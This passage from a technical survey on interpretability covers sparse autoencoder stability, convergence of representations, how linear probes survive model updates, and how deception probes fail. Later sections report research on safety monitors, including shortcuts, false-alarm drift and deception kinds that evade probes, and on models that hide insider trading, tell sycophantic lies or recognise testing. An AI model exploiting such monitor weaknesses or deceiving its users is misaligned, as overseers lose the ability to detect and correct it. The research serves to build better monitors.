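One way to make SAEs more consistent is to constrain each latent's encoder and decoder directions. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) computed the dot product $w_i \cdot d_i$ of each latent's encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. The values formed two groups, with many latents well aligned and many others close to zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar split for cosine similarity. Better-aligned latents were more likely to reappear in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

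Their method therefore forces the product to be 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the encoder uses

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i.$$

Taking the dot product with $d_i$ gives $a_i \cdot d_i + 1 - a_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Leaving biases aside, if the activation vector is 3 times $d_i$, the encoder now measures 3. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% were dead under standard training and almost none under aligned training. Aligned training also improved reconstruction, and two aligned runs on Gemma 2 2B stayed closer to each other throughout training than two standard runs. The experiments covered only Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

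Aligned training can't determine which tiling is right. In the circle example, each latent uses the same unit vector for its encoder and decoder, so their dot product is already 1 in both runs. The method removes one source of disagreement between runs, but their tilings can still differ by a rotation.

Archetypal SAEs constrain the dictionary itself, and researchers dispute whether this makes it more stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) required each decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed cluster centres of activation vectors, with a small deviation allowed. On the image network DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for ReLU SAEs, and reconstruction was about as good as TopK's.

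Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the archetypal dictionaries are already identical before training begins, because every run uses the same reference points as its starting dictionary. The TopK runs start from different random dictionaries. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting dictionary.

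| SAE | Distance between runs, DINOv2 | Distance between runs, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so a lower distance means greater stability. Runs with the same start agreed more closely without the archetypal constraint. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, archetypal runs with different random starts moved closer together over 50 million tokens, from a distance of 0.88 to about 0.35. Ordinary TopK runs reached about 0.17 over the same tokens.

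They also found that the public code for archetypal SAEs doesn't centre the activations around zero, although the paper describes this step. Without centring, cosine similarity can be misleading. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves two vectors pointing in opposite directions.

The evidence favours the shared-start explanation, though it comes from a narrower study than the original. Brzozowski and Chung used one class of images and one layer of one language model, and didn't vary the settings. They also invented a competing method. Their criticism leaves open whether archetypal dictionaries are better in other respects, such as how well they line up with the directions an image classifier uses for its classes. A shared start is a good way to make an analysis repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the data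 led separate runs to the same answer.

### Splitting and absorption

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its size. A larger SAE may replace one general latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Suppose a network encodes coloured shapes by adding a vector for one of three colours to a vector for one of three shapes. All six vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An SAE could use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active at a time and a total activation of 2. Or it could use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with one active at a time and an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both versions rebuild every vector exactly, but the nine-latent version has a lower sparsity penalty. The penalty would therefore favour that version in an SAE with room for nine latents, even though the network encodes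 colour and shape separately.

In *feature absorption*, a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words starting with L that may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. The sparsity penalty can also cause this. If the network encodes "lion" as $u + v$, where $u$ means "starts with L" and $v$ is specific to lions, using both latents incurs a penalty of 2. A lion latent pointing along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the vector alone with a penalty of 1.41. The network still encodes the first letter along $u$, and a linear probe could read it there, but anyone relying on the L latent would miss that "lion" starts with L.

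Measurements suggest that feature splitting and absorption both depend on the SAE's design and where in the network it is trained. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs split features more than ReLU SAEs. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, trained on MLPs, but their test was designed mainly for the residual stream. They also doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, because longer training increases absorption but made their SAEs' features more similar across seeds.

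Bhalla and colleagues measured how well SAEs recover known shapes by mixing curves and surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and training dictionaries of 512 latents on the result. A small group of latents captured each shape best when $k$, the number of active latents, was about 4. With fewer active latents, the SAE split each shape among latents that it also used for other things. With more, many redundant latents responded to each point. In language models, they found that some latents divided a concept more finely than necessary and others duplicated each other. The number of latents in a dictionary therefore isn't a count of the network's features.

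### Certifying a model from a catalogue

*Toy Models of Superposition* raised the hope of listing every feature in a model. Checking what each feature does might then make it possible to establish, for example, that the model will never lie. A partial list would not be enough, because the missing features could be exactly the ones that matter.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that this strategy relies on what he called the *strong feature hypothesis*. It combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode everything they represent as directions, with the assumption that people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. If both held, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation. Smith accepted that networks encode many features as directions, but he doubted that they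 encode all of them that way, and doubted even more that each would have a simple meaning.

Smith asked whether "dog" is a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and whether a network should have a direction for dogs, a direction for greyhounds, or both. There is no obvious right answer, so there may be no natural list of features for an SAE to converge on. A bigger dictionary doesn't help, since a large enough one could give every data point its own latent. He compared this to Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, and so misses the point of a number system.

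Some directions may also serve a function inside the network without representing anything in the input. They would resemble a program's loop counter, whose value makes sense only to someone who knows about the loop. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it most, which might tell them little about such a direction. Smith saw a milder case in small Pythia models, where latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural looked more specialised in the text that activated them most.

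Smith's most serious objection to certification is that a network may act on something that no part of it explicitly represents, the tacit representation that Dennett described. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer a move because it came out best in a long search through possible continuations, and the reasons for that preference need not be written down anywhere. If a language model's pursuit of a goal worked like that, a complete and correct catalogue of its features could still contain no entry for the goal. Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the example shows only what is possible, but certification requires ruling out such possibilities. He thought SAEs could still be perfectly useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, which doesn't require ruling anything out.

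Defenders of catalogues can point to evidence that wasn't available in 2024, when Smith said he knew of no sign, even in toy models, that SAEs converge on a true set of features. Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment provides such a sign, at least where the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. In GPT-2, the latents that recur across most seeds account for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance, and few latents are stable in a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A catalogue could also list planes and curves as well as single directions, which would allow it to include the circle. Bhalla and colleagues have a method for finding the groups of latents that represent such shapes,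 based on which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other.

That is a good case for using catalogues to describe what a network usually does. It is a weaker case for using them in certification, because the evidence that unstable latents matter little comes from averages over ordinary text. A feature that matters once in a million tokens barely affects the average loss, but it could still decide whether a model lies in some unusual situation. Rarely active latents are also more likely to be unstable. In addition, a catalogue from one seed omits interpretable latents that other seeds find and whatever is in the unexplained variance.

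Smith later reviewed his own essay and decided he should have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He had come to see it as fatally flawed because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it, we still have to explain how the latent detects the concept. This is a good objection to treating a catalogue as an explanation. It is less damaging to a catalogue used only for detection, because a smoke alarm is useful even to people who don't know how it works. A more modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks work mainly with directions that people may not be able to interpret, seemed more defensible to Smith, but he remained sceptical of it.

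He also thought that the field had moved away from treating latents as a network's true variables and towards using SAEs as approximate tools for exploration. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, similarly recommends presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several, and reporting how many are dead, how many are duplicates and how stable they are across seeds.

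## Whether encodings persist through training and across networks

SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features from the same network. The network's own encodings might also have been different if it had been trained from other starting weights or for longer. This matters for reusing probes, because a direction that separates nouns from verbs in one network may not separate them in another.

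### What two networks can have in common

The strictest comparison matches individual neurons. Networks A and B, which each held colour and shape in two neurons, produce the same outputs, but no neuron in A has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with any neuron in B. A less strict comparison, of subspaces, fits a linear map from one network's activations to the other's. For A and B, the fit is perfect.

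One can also avoid axes altogether by asking which inputs each network treats as similar. A common measure of this is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations for the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F},$$

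where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting the activations, reordering the neurons, or multiplying everything by one number doesn't change it, so A and B score exactly 1. Yet A's colour probe, applied unchanged to B, is right only 75% of the time.

Stretching a single direction changes the CKA score. If $c$ encodes colour and $s$ encodes shape, comparing $(c, s)$ with $(10c, s)$ gives 0.71, even though a linear probe can read both features perfectly from either representation. CKA is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular probe will transfer.

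*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a looser measure. For each input, it finds the $k$ inputs with the closest activations in each network and computes the fraction that the two lists share, then averages this fraction over all inputs. Three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as three at 0, 1 and 3, so the measure scores the two arrangements as identical.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

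In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations grow more alike as they become more capable, even across different architectures and between image and text models. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data.

To test this across images and text, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared nearest neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest agreement was about 0.16, using 10 neighbours among 1,024 picture–caption pairs. This is well above the $10/1{,}023 \approx 0.01$ expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. They left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

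Network size can inflate such scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and that this baseline rises with the networks' width. If both networks have $d$ neurons with independent random activations of equal variance, CKA over $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(d+n-1)$. Two unrelated networks with 4,096 neurons each, compared on 1,024 inputs, would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

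Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs, so that a picture of a dog may be paired with the caption for a bridge. They recompute the score on many shuffles, choosing the best pair of layers afresh each time, and count only similarity above nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend towards convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Similarity in which inputs are neighbours remained, but similarity in the distances between those neighbours did not. They call the remaining claim, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

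Whether representations converge globally remains an open question, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that neighbour agreement collapses on larger sets of inputs and inferred that networks share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the set grows. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs but only 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is hard to attribute the contrast between them to scale alone.

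Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The objection seems fair, because Barenholtz's word vectors contained a good deal of geography just from which words appear together. Networks trained on similar text could therefore develop similar representations by learning the same statistics.

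Shared nearest neighbours don't guarantee that a linear probe can read the same information from two networks. If a row of points is bent into a horseshoe, each point keeps its nearest neighbours, but no single direction rises steadily from one end of the row to the other. A linear probe can therefore read a point's position in the straight row but not in the bent one. Even when two networks' geometry matches closely, as in McCann's separately trained transformers, a probe trained on one needs a fitted rotation before it works on the other.

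### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks can solve the same task perfectly but compute the answer in different ways. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) with small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 6 makes 4. The networks placed the numbers around circles, much as Mistral does with days of the week, but differed in how they used those circles to compute the answer.

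On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 120 degrees, which is 4. Since the network holds coordinates instead of angles, it has to multiply them:

$$\cos 120° = \cos 30°\cos 90° - \sin 30°\sin 90° = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5.$$

The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires only addition.

| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
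|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 0°, 120° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 10 + 6 | 300°, 180° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 | 330°, 150° | none | 0 |

All four sums equal 4 on the clock. The first three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, since 60 and 240 degrees are opposite directions. Each possible answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the circle like a pizza. Later layers only have to compute which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for 11 + 5 because the midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle aren't opposite on the rest.

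A transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while one that had to attend equally to both numbers learned the pizza algorithm. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. A probe only for circles in the input vectors would have found them in both kinds of network. In a 2025 paper, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. This is compatible with the original result, because two networks can use the same abstract algorithm and still differ in the intermediate values that an intervention would have to change.

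### The same picture, built differently

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares networks that each generate one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running the network over every pixel also produces a picture of each hidden neuron's activations, which shows everything the neuron does.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site bred new ones by mutating the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to teach networks of the same architecture to draw the same images. The outputs matched closely, but the hidden neurons looked very different. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, the neurons showed recognisable parts and symmetries, and changing one weight could open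 and close the mouth. In the trained copy, changing a weight tended to distort the image without any meaningful pattern.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the organisation of the trained networks it studies a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network builds related things separately, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. The paper suggests that large models may have the same problem, and that it may make them worse at generalising and at continuing to learn.

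The image networks show that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal organisation. They are less informative about language models. Each image network learns a single picture, so it gains nothing by reusing a part elsewhere, whereas a language model is trained on the same words and constructions in billions of contexts. The training histories also differ in more than the algorithm, since Picbreeder's visitors were not aiming at a fixed target. Single-neuron pictures can also make a representation look more tangled than it is, as they would for network B. McCoy and colleagues were able to move words between roles in GPT-OSS, which is some evidence against thorough fracturing, at least for sentence structure. Kumar and colleagues' case about large models rests mainly on examples of inconsistent behaviour, so it remains a hypothesis.

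### One network during pretraining

Following one network over time removes some of these differences, since its later weights develop from its earlier ones. The simplest method is to fit a new probe at every saved checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) did this with probes that classify statements as true or false, using OLMo-3 7B, a language model with published intermediate checkpoints. With a million labelled examples, probe error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. Truth became easier to read, but the direction could still have changed, since each checkpoint had its own probe.

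How strongly training acts on an encoding can change independently of how easy it is to read. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the loss gradient, which indicates how changes in the activations would affect the model's predictions, lies in the subspace that a probe uses. They compared this share with that of a random subspace and subtracted the result for a control task. Across 19 checkpoints, the first clear peak in this measure came before the steepest rise in readability for 11 of 12 linguistic properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. For several properties, the gradient share then fell while the probe kept working, so a property may remain readable after the loss has become less sensitive to it.

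The network's response to an encoding also develops during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B lists that pair names with tasks and asked which task belonged to one of the names. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations away from the wrong answer and towards the right one, along directions taken from a probe. This corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. They used different layers at different checkpoints, which may explain some of the improvement.

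Testing whether an encoding stays in place requires a *frozen* probe, fitted at an early checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. Another design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. The paper concludes from the better design's result that the link between hidden states and correctness doesn't depend on specific weights. One training run can't establish that, because training produced the final weights by updating those at step 200,000.

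### Frozen probes after fine-tuning

Developers often modify a model after releasing it, so a monitor built for the old version may have to work on the new one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. It kept the probes fixed while the models went through twelve kinds of update, giving 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe seed.

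After *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits, the AUC dropped by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the existing weights, it dropped by that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the fine-tuning started from a quantised model. Over all updates, such drops were most common for personal information probes, at 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. These percentages are less precise than the number of cases suggests, because the fine-tuning results come from only eight separately trained updates.

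Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that larger changes did much less damage to probes. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. Between the base models and their successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original set of prompts.

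Such a turn can be harmless because the old probe still captures most of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.998. If the direction turns by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, the old probe captures $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of that separation, or 3.5 standard deviations, and the AUC is 0.993. In practice the probes kept even more of the separation than the cosine of the angle predicts.

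These studies may conflict partly because of the property being probed. The refusal monitor was the most stable of Duan's four monitors, and it used XSTest, the same prompts on which Tsatsos trained his probes. Tsatsos also chose layers where the distinction was clearest, while Duan tested six fixed layers. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

An encoding can also change more at one stage of training than at another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes that detect whether OLMo models are being tested. The direction in the 7B base model had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the directions in its post-trained versions, an angle of about 44 degrees. Between successive post-trained versions, the similarity was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees.

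A stable AUC still doesn't mean that a monitor behaves as before, because AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release. The probes' directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, with AUC changing by no more than 0.0058 in any of 18 comparisons. But the scores along those directions shifted enough that the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst comparison, the probe flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts. If harmless scores are normally distributed, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce that increase without changing the ranking.

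### Has the information moved or gone?

When a frozen probe fails, the network may have lost the information or moved it. Suppose fine-tuning changes network A's activations from $(c, s)$ to $(s, c)$, where $c$ encodes colour and $s$ encodes shape. The old colour probe now reads shape and does no better than chance, but a new probe reads colour perfectly. If fine-tuning instead changes the activations to $(0, s)$, both the old probe and any new one fail.

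In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the old probes had lost. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probes to the mapped activations. For personal information, this brought the AUC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Fitting the map on randomly paired prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

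*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that training small models can change how information is encoded or remove it, at least in any form a linear probe can read. During ordinary continued training, the performance of frozen probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps, but a fitted linear map (plus a constant) restored it in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also stretched or sheared. In another experiment, the training objective pulled activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Newly trained probes then failed too, even though the model predicted text as well as before.

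Refitting a probe can recover only part of the accuracy lost during further training. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe for the name–task pairs as an OLMo-3 model learned to write code through reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The information behind the other half may be gone, or it may have moved to another layer or into a nonlinear form. We can't tell which from this comparison.

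A refitted probe can also succeed when the old encoding has not survived. It might compute the property from other encoded information, as a probe could compute whether colour and shape match from separate encodings of each. The label-free map is somewhat safer because it is fitted without labels for the property, but it can have the same problem. If an updated model stopped encoding whether a word is a noun but kept a separate direction for each word, a linear map could rebuild the old noun direction from the word directions.

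Training can change how a network uses an encoding while the encoding stays readable. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how well six base language models and their post-trained versions judged whether statements containing a negation were true. Probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the base models answered badly and their post-trained versions answered well. To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from one version into the other at chosen layers and tokens. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement was in the activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training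 made their answers less accurate on average, although probes could still tell the two apart well.

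## How to use probes without assuming a localised encoding

A probe's accuracy shows at most that information is recoverable. The table lists the minimum evidence needed for that claim and four others, along with a result that would refute each.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A probe from a class fixed in advance beats the baselines on new examples | Probes of that class do no better than the baselines, even with plenty of labelled data |
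| Used | Changing the encoding changes the output as the content predicts, and random changes of the same size don't | The output stays the same after the information is gone from every place where probes could read it |
| Localised to a named part | A probe limited to that part does as well as one that reads everything | The limited probe does clearly worse |
| Unique | Without that part, new probes elsewhere do no better than the baselines | A new probe still succeeds |
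| Stable under a named change | A probe fitted before the change keeps its error rates afterwards, at the same threshold | The old probe fails and a refitted one succeeds |

These are minimum requirements, so meeting one doesn't prove the claim. Uniqueness needs its own test because a transformer carries information forward, so several layers can each pass the test for localisation. A search can refute uniqueness but can't fully establish it, since the claim covers every other part of the network. The tests in the first two rows also depend on how flexible the tools are. A large nonlinear probe can compute a property itself, and almost any algorithm passes an intervention test if the alignment map is unrestricted.

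### A procedure

1. State the claim and decide what the labels mean. If a model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it would normally say but agrees with its character. Someone has to decide whether that counts as a lie.
2. Fix the class of probes, the layer and the token before looking at test results. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompts used to train deception probes explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance. Choosing the best prompts after the test would therefore flatter the result.
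3. Add baselines. Control tasks can expose memorised words, and static word vectors can expose word associations, but the format of the examples can also give the answer away. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. There were only 12 facts per subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template of the lies.
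4. Test the probe on kinds of input that were absent from its training data, without adjusting the threshold.
5. Intervene on what the probe found, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.
6. Remove what the probe found, then search for a second encoding.
7. Refit with other seeds and other samples of the data. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so a new seed alone should change little. A fresh sample is the harder test.

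### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to flag answers in which its chatbot contradicts what it would say if asked neutrally. Its researchers collect 4,000 short answers about geography and chemistry, half of them false. They decide in advance to use a linear probe on the last token of each answer, at layer 20 of 40.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New answers on the same subjects | 96% correct |
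| The same design applied to static word vectors | 58% correct |
| Answers about law | 91% correct |
| Answers given while playing a character | 62% correct |
| New characters, after adding 500 in-character answers to the training data | 90% correct |
| Pushing true statements towards "false" along the probe's direction | The model endorses 79% of them, down from 85% |
| The same push along random directions | The model endorses 84% |
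| A new probe after removing the first one's direction | 94% correct |
| Ten probes fitted to different halves of the data | They agree on 97% of answers, but their directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.55 |

A probe can recover the information, and word associations explain little of the result. The 62% shows that the first probe relied partly on something other than falsehood, perhaps whether the answer followed the prompt. The extra training data mostly fixed this. The later tests use the refitted probe, which still scores 96% on ordinary answers. The intervention gives some evidence that the model uses the direction, but the effect is small.

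The 94% result shows that other directions also carry the information, but not that the model stored it twice. Suppose a network writes $t$, which is +1 for true and −1 for false, onto one neuron, and both that neuron and a second one contain the same random noise $n$, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The activation vector is $(t+n,\ n)$. The best linear probe subtracts the second neuron from the first and gets $t$ exactly. Removing the probe's direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, leaves a multiple of $t + 2n$, from which a new probe is still right 95% of the time, even though the network wrote $t$ onto only one neuron.

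Real networks give similar results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe in Llama 3.3 70B to several kinds of truth at once, removed its direction and repeated the process. They found five directions at right angles to one another, each accurate across the different kinds of truth. This is good evidence against a single truth direction but weaker evidence for five separate encodings.

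The company's researchers can run a stricter test by removing from the activations the direction between the average "true" and average "false" vectors. No linear probe at that layer and token can then get a lower training loss than one that always gives the same answer. In the two-neuron example, this removes the first neuron and leaves only noise. They run the rest of the model on the edited activations and fit a new probe at layer 28, which is 92% accurate. The information must have reached layer 28 some other way, perhaps from an earlier token or in a nonlinear form, so the first probe did not find the only encoding.

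The ten refitted probes agree closely even though their directions differ, because activations barely vary along some directions and a probe's weights there hardly affect its answers. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma w_B}}.$$

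If two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 1 and 0.01, probes with weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.71, but a similarity of 0.995 when weighted by the neurons' variances. In one set of experiments, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity.

The company can still use its probe. If the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, 96% accuracy means that a threshold with 1% false alarms catches about 88% of false answers. If one answer in a thousand is false, then out of a million answers the probe catches 880 of the 1,000 false ones and wrongly flags 9,990 true ones. Only 8% of its alarms are correct, so the company can't use it to block answers automatically. But it can send the flagged answers to a slower and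 more expensive checker, which would then process about 1% of all answers, including 88% of the false ones.

### Detecting deception on unfamiliar inputs

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested deception probes on unfamiliar inputs in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained some probes on Llama 3.3 70B using facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and others using role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. They then tested the probes on cases where the model deceived without being directly told to, such as by hiding insider trading. The AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

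In the honest/dishonest training data, however, the stated facts are true in both cases and only the instruction differs, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for problems like this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three models factual questions under a standard *system prompt* (the instruction that precedes a conversation) and again under prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They collected 8,916 answers and counted one as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

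They first scored each answer under the prompt that produced it, so a probe could do well just by telling the two prompts apart. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. In a separate test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "[11]" and "(13)". The table shows the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful.

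| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

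The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They note that its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its 0.976 under the character prompt is more informative. Still, on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this formatting test and two similar ones but only 0.171 under the character prompt, so other shortcuts probably remain. Their definition of a lie also matters, since a probe that follows the character's beliefs might be right for detecting insincerity.

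Ying and colleagues found a similar weakness with *sycophantic* lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUC of about 0.55 on these lies, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also attributes the fragility of probes to narrow training data. After adding varied writing styles to the training set, Kumar reports an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on unfamiliar styles.

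Broad training may not be the best approach. Natarajan and colleagues improved AUC by only 0.032 with a single universal probe, but by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception after the fact. They therefore recommend a separate probe for each threat. Either way, someone must anticipate which kinds of deception matter, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained probes.

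### Probes in Gemini

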